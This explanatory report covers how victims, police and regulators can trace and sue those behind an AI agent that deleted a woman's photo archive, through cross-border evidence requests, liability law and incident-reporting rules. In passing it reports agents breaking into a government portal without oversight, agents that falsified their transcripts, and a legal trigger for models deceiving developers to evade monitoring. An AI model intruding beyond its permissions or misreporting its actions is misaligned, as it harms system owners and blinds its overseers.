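Suppose again that the woman was on holiday for three weeks and reports the deletion on day 21. The storage company still has its log. By day 25, a fingerprint match suggests that the US company's model wrote the messages. That company deletes its session logs after 30 days, and the firm doesn't have zero retention. The firm's server was in its own office, so no cloud provider can identify the firm.

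If the prosecutor relied on mutual legal assistance alone and sent the request on day 35, the log would already be gone. A reply after ten months would arrive around day 335. The company would still have the firm's billing records, but it could no longer tell which of its customers had made the calls.

If the police use the contact points instead, a preservation request could reach the company on day 26, four days before the log is due to be deleted. Germany then has until at least day 86 to send the formal request, and the log stays preserved while the United States considers that request.

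| Route | When the company must save the log | What the police could get |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance alone | After it has been deleted | Probably nothing |
| Preservation request, then mutual legal assistance | Day 26 | The name and the log, around day 335 |
| Preservation request, then a voluntary reply | Day 26 | The name, perhaps around day 40 |
| EU production order, if it applies | Day 26 | The name by day 36; the log only if American law doesn't prevent it |

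The preservation request doesn't speed up the rest of the procedure, but it keeps the log from being deleted in the meantime. If investigators relied on mutual legal assistance alone, the log would survive only if the company kept its sessions for about eleven months, which is longer than the six-month minimum in the AI Act.

The police took a risk by waiting for the fingerprint match, because the log would have been lost if they had waited another five days. They could instead have sent preservation requests to every major model host on day 22, giving the folder name and the time of the deletion. A false match would do little harm to privacy, since the host would only keep one customer's session a while longer without showing it to anyone.

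If the agent is still writing to the woman, the police have another chance to identify the account. Each reply from her goes into a new session log, which the host will keep for 30 days, so a canary planted on day 26 could identify the account as late as day 56. But the new log might not contain the deletion.

Once the police have the firm's name, they have to send a new request to Singapore. It would go to the Attorney-General's Chambers, which can help a country that has no treaty with Singapore if that country promises to help in return. Singapore normally requires dual criminality, so the question of intent would come up again. If this request also takes ten months, and Germany needs 15 days to prepare it, the firm's records would arrive about 315 days after the police learn the name. That would be around day 650 if the name came with the log on day 335, or around day 355 if the US company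 had volunteered it on day 40.

That is well within the five years German prosecutors normally have for such offences, but the firm may not keep its logs that long. Singapore's computer crime law covers people who act from Singapore against a computer abroad, so the police there could open their own investigation and move much faster. To do so, they would need to suspect that someone at the firm had known what the agent was doing. The German police should also avoid alerting the firm too early. Under the EU regulation, they would have to tell the firm about an order for its data, but they can delay doing so if it would endanger the investigation.

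The log from the US company might show that the firm asked only for product images and had no warning of what the agent would do. The prosecutor would then probably have to drop the case, almost a year after the woman reported it. Her lawyer could still ask to see the file for use in a civil claim.

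## How can a private victim identify and sue a party abroad?

If the prosecutor drops the case, the woman can still sue for damages, but she has to pay for the investigation herself. She must find out who ran the agent, serve them with court papers, prove her claim and then collect the money.

### Asking a court for the deployer's name

In the early 1970s Norwich Pharmacal, a company with a patent on a chemical used in animal feed, discovered that someone was importing the chemical into Britain without its permission. The customs authority knew the importers' names but wouldn't disclose them. The House of Lords ordered it to disclose them in 1973, and English courts have made similar orders, called Norwich Pharmacal orders, ever since. The applicant has to show a good arguable case that someone wronged them, and that they need the information to act against that person. The holder of the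 information must also have been involved in the wrong, even if innocently. A model host whose servers produced a deletion command would probably count as involved.

English courts long doubted that they could make such an order against a company abroad. A rule change in October 2022 let them do so when the applicant wants to identify a potential defendant and intends to sue in England. Within two months, in *LMN v Bitflyer*, a cryptocurrency exchange that had lost money to hackers used the new rule to get customer information from exchanges overseas. A victim in London could try the same against the US company, but the woman can't because she has no reason to sue in England.

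In American federal courts, a victim can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and then ask the judge for permission to subpoena companies that may know who Doe is. The victim needs permission because the two sides normally have to confer before either can demand evidence, and they can't confer while one of them is unknown. Some victims sue before they know whose software harmed them. Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students* reports that a group of Pennsylvania families sued a private school and several unnamed AI companies over sexual images of at least 59 girls.

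Judges generally want the plaintiff to show that Doe is a real person or company, that the plaintiff has tried other ways of finding them, and that the claim has some merit. In *Order Granting Service and Discovery* (2025), a court let the blockchain company Nibi, which had sent digital assets to fraudsters posing as a bank, issue subpoenas. Even a successful applicant may get very little information. The law blog Internet Cases, in *K-Pop companies seek U.S. court's help to unmask anonymous YouTubers*, describes a case in which the plaintiff could obtain only each Doe's name, street address, phone number and email address from three cryptocurrency exchanges. Users had 14 days to object.

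A John Doe suit would also work poorly for the woman, because the American court would need jurisdiction over Doe. A Singapore firm whose agent deleted a German archive has little connection with California apart from its use of the API.

### Evidence for a lawsuit in another country

Section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code was written for cases like hers. It lets a federal court order someone in the United States to provide evidence for a foreign lawsuit. The judge first checks three conditions:

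1. The company that holds the evidence resides or is found in the court's district.
2. The evidence is for use before a foreign court. The lawsuit need not have started, but the applicant must have a serious plan to bring it.
3. The applicant is the foreign court or an interested person, such as a future claimant.

The judge can still refuse, and the Supreme Court set out the factors to consider in *Intel v. Advanced Micro Devices* (2004). A request is weaker if the company will be a party to the foreign case, because the foreign court can then order disclosure itself. The judge also considers whether the foreign court would welcome the help, whether the applicant is trying to get around foreign limits on gathering evidence, and whether the request is too intrusive or burdensome.

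The woman meets the three conditions if her lawyer has prepared a claim against the unknown deployer. American judges have often helped claimants suing in German courts. Her main difficulty is that searching customers' sessions would burden the company, so she should keep the search as narrow as the one in the prosecutor's request and ask only for the customer's name and address. She is unlikely to get the session log this way. If the host counts as a communications provider, American law lets it give her the name but has no exception for disclosing customers' text in response to a civil subpoena.

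The account holder may get a chance to fight the request. In Public Citizen's *Movant J. Doe's Notice of Motion and Motion to Quash* (2023), an anonymous person asked a California court to block a subpoena under section 1782. This safeguard matters because a company that wants to silence a critic can also claim to be planning a lawsuit abroad.

The log may disappear before any judge reads her application. She can't use the preservation requests available to the police, and a company that is only a witness generally has no duty to save evidence until it receives a subpoena. But under American law a company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect to be sued. Her lawyer should therefore immediately tell the US company in writing that she may sue it as well as its customer. This slightly weakens her section 1782 application, but losing the log would hurt her far more.

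### Who runs ClothOff?

The app ClothOff uses AI to turn photos of clothed people into fake nudes. A girl in New Jersey was 14 when, according to her lawsuit, a classmate used it on a photo of her at the beach. Her lawyer, Shane Vogt, explains in Indicator's *Taking an AI nudifier to court* that she first sued users of such sites to find out what had happened and which images they had used. Because the claims involved child pornography law, people invoked their right not to incriminate themselves, which made it extremely difficult to get information from anyone.

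In October 2025 she sued the alleged operators: AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., registered in the British Virgin Islands, and two siblings in Minsk, Belarus. A Guardian investigation had linked the siblings to the app. The Italian data protection authority had issued an order against the same company that month, as Liguori and Ciapparelli (2025) report in *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff*.

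The investigative group Bellingcat had found leads in other countries. Its report *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) describes how ClothOff told customers to buy video game keys from a seller on the marketplace G2A, then credited them with "coins" to spend on making images. One seller account gave the address of a company in Delaware, and another gave the address of a company in New Zealand. Both companies had links to a Russian businessman based in Valencia, Spain, who did not respond to Bellingcat's questions. The face of ClothOff's supposed chief executive, who had given an interview to an AI blog, appeared to be AI-generated.

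These findings don't settle who controls the app, because the people who handle ClothOff's payments may not run it, and Bellingcat describes the network as loose. But the payment trail shows a lawyer which companies to subpoena. ClothOff and a similar site, DrawNudes, used the same account at Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, and dealers for the network also took money through PayPal and Stripe. Financial companies must verify their customers' identities, so their records are likely to be more reliable than anything on ClothOff's website, although an account may belong to a low-level dealer or someone standing in for the real owner.

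### Delivering the papers

A court normally can't decide a case until the defendant has received the claim. Between most trading countries, the Hague Service Convention of 1965 sets the procedure for delivering it. The court or the claimant's lawyer sends the papers to a central authority in the defendant's country, which has them delivered under local law and returns a certificate. If no certificate arrives within six months despite every reasonable effort to obtain one, a German or American court may go ahead with the case.

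Claimants suing an online business often prefer to serve papers by email. American judges can allow this if no treaty forbids it. The Hague Service Convention lets countries object to delivery by post and similar routes, and China has done so. In *Smart Study Co., LTD v. Shenzhenshixindajixieyouxiangongsi*, as described by the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, a US appeals court therefore held that a company could not serve two defendants in China by email, even in an emergency, and upheld the dismissal of the claims against them.

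Judges have more freedom over how defendants are served when the convention doesn't apply. The United Arab Emirates has not joined it, and the law firm Freshfields describes a case in which a judge let plaintiffs serve a defendant there through his American lawyers. The convention also doesn't apply if the defendant's address is unknown. In the Nibi case, the court let the company serve the fraudsters by sending a digital token to their cryptocurrency wallets.

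The plaintiff still has to show that the message is likely to arrive. According to Fox Rothschild's *Federal court approves email and website service on foreign defendant*, a court in New Jersey allowed service by email partly because another court had already approved the same method for that defendant. In *Karcz v. El Mezouak* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey allowed a plaintiff without a lawyer to use alternative service but refused early discovery.

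Indicator expected serving the defendants to be the biggest obstacle in the ClothOff case. The company should be easier to serve than the siblings, because a British Virgin Islands company must have a registered agent on the islands. To serve the siblings, the plaintiff needs an address in Belarus, which is also a party to the convention, or a judge's permission to use another method. ClothOff sent Fox News a statement about the lawsuit, denying that anyone could use its product on images of minors. The statement would help to show that someone at ClothOff reads its messages.

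The family was still fighting the case in 2026, according to the radio station New Jersey 101.5, whose report mentions no judgment and no appearance by the defendants. They want the court to order the site taken down and its content erased. Fox News' *Teen girl sues AI company ClothOff over fake nude images* reports that they also want damages. ClothOff's main address had 1.98 million visits in the month the girl sued, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*.

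San Francisco's city attorney has got further with a public lawsuit against similar sites. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Complaint* (2024) put their combined traffic at more than 200 million visits in six months. By February 2026, the city had served eight defendants, settled with two and expected default judgments against at least three because they never responded. It had still not served one defendant after 18 months. Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, reports that 11 of the sites had shut down, at least in California.

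One of the companies facing a default judgment is Itai Tech, which older versions of at least three ClothOff sites listed as their owner, according to Bellingcat. A default judgment may not produce any money, but a court can also order domain registrars and payment companies in its own country to stop serving the site. Such an order may help the girl in New Jersey more than damages she can't collect.

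### Which court, and whose law?

The woman in Germany would like to sue at home. The EU's main jurisdiction regulation, Brussels I Recast, lets a victim sue a defendant from another member state in the place where the harm occurred. For defendants outside the EU, such as the US company and the Singapore firm, the regulation mostly leaves jurisdiction to national law. Section 32 of Germany's Code of Civil Procedure has a similar rule, so a German court could hear her claim against either company.

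European courts have issued orders against American developers. In March 2026, a court in Amsterdam ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from generating images in the Netherlands that undress people without their consent. KiprInform's *Dutch court orders xAI and Grok to stop generating nonconsensual "undressing" images* (2026) puts the penalty at €100,000 a day. Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that combats online abuse, brought the case with a victims' fund. Offlimits did not have to trace any image to a user, because it challenged what Grok could do rather than seeking damages for one incident.

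A second EU regulation, Rome II, determines which country's law applies. Its general rule is to apply the law of the country where the damage occurred. This points to Germany, where the woman lives and the storage company keeps her photos. The answer would be less clear if the company had stored them in Ireland. Rome II doesn't cover violations of privacy, so a German court would apply a national rule to the intrusion itself, and that rule also lets her choose German law.

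However, Germany's general rule on carelessness protects only property and certain other rights, and the woman doesn't own the disks that held her photos. Lawyers disagree about whether the rule protects data on someone else's server. Deliberate deletion is easier to sue over because it is a crime, but the deletion here may not have been deliberate.

### Claims with gaps in the evidence

A claim can succeed even if the trail of evidence is incomplete. German courts have faced a similar problem in illegal file-sharing cases, where a copyright owner could trace a film to a household's internet connection but not to a person. The Federal Court of Justice presumes that the holder of the connection was responsible if nobody else could use it at the time. A holder who denies responsibility has to explain who else had access. A court could reasonably treat an account with a model host the same way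 and require the firm in Singapore to explain who else might have run its agent.

If a court can't tell which of several deployers caused the loss, section 830 of the German Civil Code makes them all liable, provided each acted wrongfully and could have caused it. This wouldn't let the woman sue every customer of the US company, since most of them did nothing wrong.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), goes further. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability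 for defective products*. If the US company offered the model in the EU before then, the older, narrower rules apply.

Any individual who suffers damage can claim, even if they didn't buy the product, but companies can't. The damage can be an injury, including a medically recognised psychological one, damage to property, or the destruction of data that the victim didn't use for work. Covering data fills the gap in German law. Compensation covers material losses, such as the cost of recovering files. It covers grief over lost family photos only as far as national law allows, and German law is strict about this.

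Mondaq's *Defective by design* explains that claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence in its possession. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and has to protect trade secrets. A set of presumptions then helps with the rest:

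| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
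| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, for instance because the technology is complex, and a defect, a causal link or both are likely | Whichever of these the claimant showed to be likely |

The defendant can rebut any of them.

### Are the presumptions fair to developers?

Developers object most to the last presumption. Every advanced AI model is complex, so they fear that courts will apply the presumption routinely and make them pay for accidents that nobody can explain. Even well-built language models make occasional mistakes, and a mistake isn't necessarily a defect. Companies may also settle weak claims to avoid disclosing how their models work.

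For example, suppose there is a 70% chance that the model was defective and, if it was, a 70% chance that the defect caused the deletion. Each is likely, so the court could presume both. But the chance that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. So the developer could lose even though there is a 51% chance that no defect in its model caused the deletion.

The reply is that the developer can rebut the presumption and has far better access to the evidence than the victim. It holds the session logs, can re-run the model and knows about earlier failures. Without a presumption, a German judge who was 70% sure on each point would have to dismiss the claim, and the developer would benefit from the absence of evidence that only it could supply. English and American courts accept a similar oddity in ordinary civil cases, where claimants have to prove each element separately to just over 50%.

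The reply is convincing as long as the developer still has the logs. If the developer has deleted them on schedule, it will struggle to rebut the last presumption, but the first won't apply, because a court can't penalise it for failing to disclose logs it no longer has.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would also have helped victims bring claims based on carelessness. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems, even before a lawsuit, and in some cases presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal mainly affects claims against deployers, because the Product Liability Directive is aimed at those who make and supply products.

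### Suing the US company

Suppose the US company released the model in January 2027 and sells access to it in both Berlin and Singapore. The calls that led to the deletion came from Singapore. The company could argue that the directive covers only what it supplies in the EU. The woman could reply that all its customers use the same model. The directive is too new for courts to have settled this.

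She would also argue that the deletion was an obvious malfunction, since collecting product images is a foreseeable use and shouldn't delete a stranger's archive. The company would probably blame the firm's agent, which had internet access and too few restrictions. This defence works only if the model was not defective. If a defect in the model and the firm's carelessness both contributed, the company owes her the full amount and has to recover the firm's share from the firm.

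The presumptions probably don't help her prove that the model was the US company's. For that she needs the match in the session logs. A fingerprint match with an 83% chance of being right wouldn't fully convince a German judge, but it might make her claim plausible enough for the court to order disclosure.

She may be able to recover damages without suing in the United States. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive also makes its importer and its authorised representative in the EU liable. The US company's Irish subsidiary might be an importer if it sells the model to European customers. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU, and that representative may well be liable too. She can enforce a German judgment against a company in Dublin without filing a new lawsuit in Ireland.

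Enforcing a German judgment in California would be harder. Courts there recognise foreign money judgments, but only if the foreign court had a sufficient basis for jurisdiction over the defendant. The company might dispute the German court's jurisdiction, since the claim arose from a Singaporean customer's use of its model. It largely loses this argument if it defends the case in Germany without contesting jurisdiction.

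The woman could instead sue in California, where the company can't easily dispute the court's jurisdiction and would have to disclose its own relevant documents. American victims are already suing developers over harm done through other companies' apps. WPLN's *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material* describes a class action by three teenagers who allege that xAI's model powered the app used to make sexual images of them. The perpetrator hadn't used Grok itself. *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (Huo, 2026) reports that by July 2026 new plaintiffs had joined and the image-model developer Stability AI was also a defendant. If claims like these succeed, victims could sometimes sue a model's developer without having to find the company behind the app.

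### Suing the firm in Singapore

The Product Liability Directive is unlikely to help the woman against the firm. A company that builds an agent for its own use can count as a manufacturer, but this firm put its agent into service in Singapore, not in the EU. She would instead have to show that the firm was careless, for example because it gave the agent unrestricted internet access or ignored earlier intrusions.

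Serving the firm should be simple once she has its name, because Singapore has joined the Hague Service Convention and the firm has a registered address. She could then win a default judgment in Germany if the firm ignored the case. But no treaty between the two countries would make that judgment enforceable in Singapore. Under common-law rules, Singapore's courts enforce a foreign money judgment only if the defendant was present in the foreign country or submitted to its courts. A firm that had no presence in Germany could therefore safely ignore the case, unless it has property there or German customers who owe it money.

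She would therefore do better to sue in Singapore. The court there clearly has jurisdiction over a local firm, can order it to produce its agent's logs, and can enforce its judgment against the firm's bank account. The lower standard of proof would also help her. The German dispute about deleted data would still come up, because Singapore's courts generally require the conduct to be a civil wrong under both their own law and the law of the place where it happened.

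Whether she sues may depend on the expense. She would need lawyers in Singapore and probably in California, but a court might award her only the cost of trying to recover the photos. If the agent also deleted other people's archives, the victims could share the cost of a lawsuit. In Germany, a qualified consumer association could bring a product liability claim on their behalf.

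## Whom must companies notify, and how do regulators work together?

A regulator could spare the woman in Germany much of this cost, because it investigates at public expense and can order companies in its own country to answer questions. But it first has to hear about the incident, and then needs help from regulators in the countries where the evidence is. Several recent laws require AI companies to report incidents, though lawmakers wrote most of these laws with catastrophes in mind.

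### What do companies have to report?

The EU's AI Act requires two groups of companies to report "serious incidents". These are deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act treats as a "systemic risk". Article 73 applies to companies that supply high-risk systems such as recruitment tools, so it will have little effect until the postponed high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

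Three American states regulate developers of "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law, SB 315, as modelled largely on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All three require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
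2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve the model behaving in one of several listed ways, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

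| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Must the company tell the victim or a government abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No victim, and no government outside the EU |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The market regulator of the EU country where it happened | No victim, and no government outside the EU |
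| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police | Neither |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority | Neither |
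| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general; in an emergency, a suitable authority | Neither |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, describes New York's 72-hour rule as a marked departure from California's deadlines, which are given in Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The duty to report also begins at different points in the two states. California requires a report only once an incident has definitely happened, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), while New York also requires one when the company reasonably believes that one has. Illinois uses reasonable belief too. This standard makes it harder for a company to delay a report because it is still investigating,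 the reason OpenAI gave for its slow warning to Australia.

Of these rules, only Article 73 makes the recipient of a report depend on where the harm occurred. If an American company's recruitment tool caused a serious incident in Germany, the company would have to tell a German regulator. The 24-hour rule in the state laws might also require a report to a foreign authority. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a report to an appropriate authority "with jurisdiction" and doesn't limit this to American authorities. If a model were about to cause deaths in Hamburg, the police there would be an obvious authority to notify.

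### Would these laws have covered the Medicare breach?

None of the state laws would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, even if all three had been in force in June 2026. Nobody was hurt, which rules out the triggers that require death or injury. The definition of catastrophic risk covers an agent breaking into a computer system without meaningful human oversight, as this one did, but the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold. No published account suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI's staff. The attack on Hugging Face came closer to meeting the fourth trigger, because some agents falsified their transcripts, but OpenAI could still have argued that this didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

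The EU duties probably didn't apply either. The agent was not a high-risk system, and Australia isn't in the EU, so there was no regulator to report to under Article 73. OpenAI sells models in the EU that fall under Article 55, but this agent was internal. Information Age quotes OpenAI's finding that the agent had deleted no data and had not kept its access to the server, which would be hard to call serious harm to property.

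Suppose the deadlines had applied. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, and the company emailed Services Australia on 10 September.

| Deadline, counted from 12 August | Report due | Days before OpenAI's email |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | 15 August | 26 |
| 5 days (EU code of practice, for serious cybersecurity breaches) | 17 August | 24 |
| 15 days (California) | 27 August | 14 |

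Any of these deadlines would have produced an earlier report, but it would have gone to an office in New York, Illinois, California or the EU, and none of those offices would have had to tell the Australian government. The deadlines also wouldn't have shortened the 54 days that OpenAI may have needed to find the breach. They start only when a company learns of an incident, so a developer that monitors its agents badly has longer to report one.

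Legislators had reason to set the thresholds high, because a regulator that received a report every time an agent misbehaved could miss the few that mattered. *California SB 53* (2025), for example, is explicitly aimed at catastrophic risks. High thresholds are sensible for choosing which incidents an emergency agency should study, but they are poorly suited to deciding whom to warn, since the victim of a small incident may have no way to learn whose agent was responsible without being notified.

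The woman's photos would count as property under the Illinois bill, which covers intangible property, but her loss falls roughly a billion dollars short of the threshold. She could try to report the incident herself in California, where the reporting system must also be open to members of the public, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Illinois's bill requires officials to review reports from developers but only permits them to review reports from the public. Victims also can't sue over a missing report. Morrison Foerster finds no private right of action in the Illinois law, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* finds none in New York's.

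The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the law most likely to require anyone to notify her. A company that suffers a personal data breach must tell its data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. The storage company would therefore probably have to tell the woman that an intruder deleted her archive, but it couldn't tell her who ran the agent.

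### What is Australia planning?

Australia's government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would create an AI safety regulator. Companies would have to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents, and the regulator could impose significant penalties on those that don't, according to Information Age. Companies would also have five other duties, including publishing safety frameworks and responding to new rules as the technology changes. The AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would independently assess models.

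A duty to report any cybersecurity incident would fill the gap that the Medicare breach exposed, because it would apply regardless of how many people died or how much money was lost. Companies would also have to report to the country where the harm occurred. But the review behind Australia's announcement only advised the government to "consider" reporting with fixed deadlines, although the Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents mandatory reporting as decided. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, and nobody has yet defined what reporting "rapidly" means. Bot Mutiny relays a Guardian report that Prime Minister Albanese didn't directly answer when asked whether the June breach would have violated the proposed laws.

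The review's proposed legal protections for companies would cover reports of near misses as well as incidents. They are modeled on Australia's existing "limited use" rule, which restricts how officials can use information that companies give the national cybersecurity agency after an attack. Near misses matter because many of the break-ins that AI agents attempted in 2026 failed, and a failed attempt may be the first sign that a developer has lost track of its agents.

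Companies with a duty to notify also need a better place to send notifications than the public inbox that OpenAI used. The American laws require a dedicated reporting system, and Australia could copy that requirement without copying the thresholds.

According to Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026), the standards would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. This would give the government leverage over OpenAI, which has many Australian customers, but much less over a developer with no Australian customers whose agents can still reach Australian websites.

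Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, argues that the regulator will be effective only if Australia joins the supply chain for frontier AI, for instance by attracting the computers that train models. Local data centres would put some evidence within the regulator's reach. But her condition seems too strict, since the threat of losing a market can also persuade a company to hand over records. The Australian Computer Society asks where the government will find people capable of investigating serious AI incidents. The society has an interest in the answer because it represents technology workers, but the question is fair, given that Services Australia took five days just to confirm a weakness in its own portal.

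### How do regulators pass cases to one another?

The most developed system belongs to Europe's data protection authorities. The woman can complain to the authority in her own German state, free of charge. If the complaint concerns a company whose main European office is in another EU country, that country's authority normally leads the investigation. For a US company with its European headquarters in Dublin, the case would proceed like this:

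1. The German authority sends the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission.
2. The Irish authority investigates. Either authority can ask the other for help, such as an inspection, and the other must reply within a month.
3. The Irish authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object.
4. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, where all the national authorities sit, makes a binding decision.

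The woman benefits because she can deal with an office in her own language while another authority questions the company, but everyone has to wait for the lead authority. Ireland has taken years to handle complaints about large technology companies. From April 2027, a new EU regulation will normally limit investigations to 15 months.

The firm in Singapore has no European office, so it would have no lead authority. Each EU authority could act alone, provided the GDPR applies. For companies with no office in the EU, it applies only if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. A firm that collects product images probably does neither. The German authority could ask its counterpart in Singapore for help, but Singapore would have no legal duty to answer.

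Outside the EU, regulators cooperate mainly through voluntary agreements. The UK and Australian privacy regulators have a memorandum of understanding that lets them share information and investigate together. The Global Privacy Enforcement Network gives authorities a list of contacts and organises joint checks of websites and apps. Online-safety regulators from countries including Australia, the UK, Ireland and South Korea formed a similar network, and Australia's eSafety Commissioner has an arrangement with the European Commission. These agreements make it easier to find the right official abroad, but none requires that official to open a case.

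The AI Act could be more useful for getting AI evidence. If a national regulator investigating a high-risk system can't get information about the general-purpose model inside it, the regulator can ask the EU's AI Office, which must send what it considers relevant within 30 days. The woman's case wouldn't qualify, because the firm's agent isn't a high-risk system.

Regulators can also turn to the authorised representative that the Act requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint. The representative must keep the model's technical documentation for ten years, give it to the AI Office on request and cooperate with regulators. It must resign if it believes the developer is breaking the Act. The documentation describes how the model works and how the developer trained it, but it doesn't contain the session log from the day the photos disappeared. Developers of open-source models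 generally don't need a representative unless the model poses a systemic risk. The firm in Singapore doesn't need one either, because it only uses a model.

### What can regulators keep to themselves?

Even a regulator that knows who caused an incident may be unable to tell its counterpart abroad. California's officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to the California Legislature. Illinois's bill has the same list. Neither list includes foreign regulators or victims. Before passing a report on, officials must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

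The public can't get the reports through freedom-of-information requests in either state. From 2029, Illinois will publish an annual summary containing only anonymised, combined figures, so a German victim could read, for example, that four incidents had occurred without learning that one of them was hers.

The European rules are slightly more open to cooperation abroad. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission and EU countries exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. If Germany and Singapore had no such agreement, a German AI regulator might be allowed to describe the incident but not to send the confidential records that prove it. Data protection officials are also bound by professional secrecy.

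There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A report may describe an unfixed security hole, and companies will write less candidly if competitors can read their reports. But a notice to a victim needs very little sensitive detail. "Our agent entered your system on 19 June" reveals no trade secret, and would have let Services Australia start checking its logs.

### Can international bodies fill the gap?

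Ten members, including the United States, the EU and Singapore, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its members include all three jurisdictions in the woman's case. In 2025 they jointly tested how reliably AI agents avoid leaking private data, helping with fraud or carrying out cyberattacks. That December they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which better describes its work developing ways to test models. The network can't order a company to hand over a log or a member to investigate.

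The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in February 2025. Its 29 items, seven of them mandatory, include what happened, how severe the harm was and which system was involved. If Australia and Illinois both used the framework, an analyst could tell whether two reports concerned the same agent. But it is voluntary, so countries can leave it out of their laws, and the OECD can't penalise a company that never files a report.

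Public databases collect incidents that companies don't report, mostly from news articles. The AI Incident Database has separate fields for the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the system. Its entry for the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* shows how little a filled-in field may reveal. It lists three incidents:

| Incident | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| A Deloitte report for the government, with invented citations | "Large language model developers" | Deloitte |
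| More than 270,000 scam emails imitating government services | "Generative AI developers" | "Cybercriminals" and MCTO3001, an analyst's label for the group |
| Reviewers who put grant applications into chatbots such as ChatGPT | OpenAI and two general categories of developer | OpenAI |

Only the grant case names a company as developer. It also lists OpenAI as deployer, although the reviewers put the applications into ChatGPT. Someone who counted incidents by deployer would therefore blame OpenAI for the reviewers' decision.

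The entry has no field for a country. Researchers at Georgetown University have separately classified some of the database's incidents, recording where the harm occurred. The AIAAIC Repository has columns for the developer, the deployer and the country. A single country column can't fully describe the woman's case, because the harm, the model host and the deployer are in three different places. Unless a database records all three locations, nobody can search it for the incidents in which a regulator would have needed help from abroad.

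### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a company in New York, copied billions of photos of faces from websites and sold police forces a tool to search them. Regulators could easily identify who was responsible because the *New York Times* had described the company in January 2020, so the case tests what regulators can do to a foreign company once they have identified it.

Clearview had no office in the EU, so it had no lead authority there and each national authority reached its own decision. They agreed that the GDPR applied because Clearview's tool monitored people's behaviour, and that the company had no legal basis for collecting images of their faces.

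| Authority | Decision | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022, with a further penalty in 2023 for not complying | €20 million, then €5.2 million |
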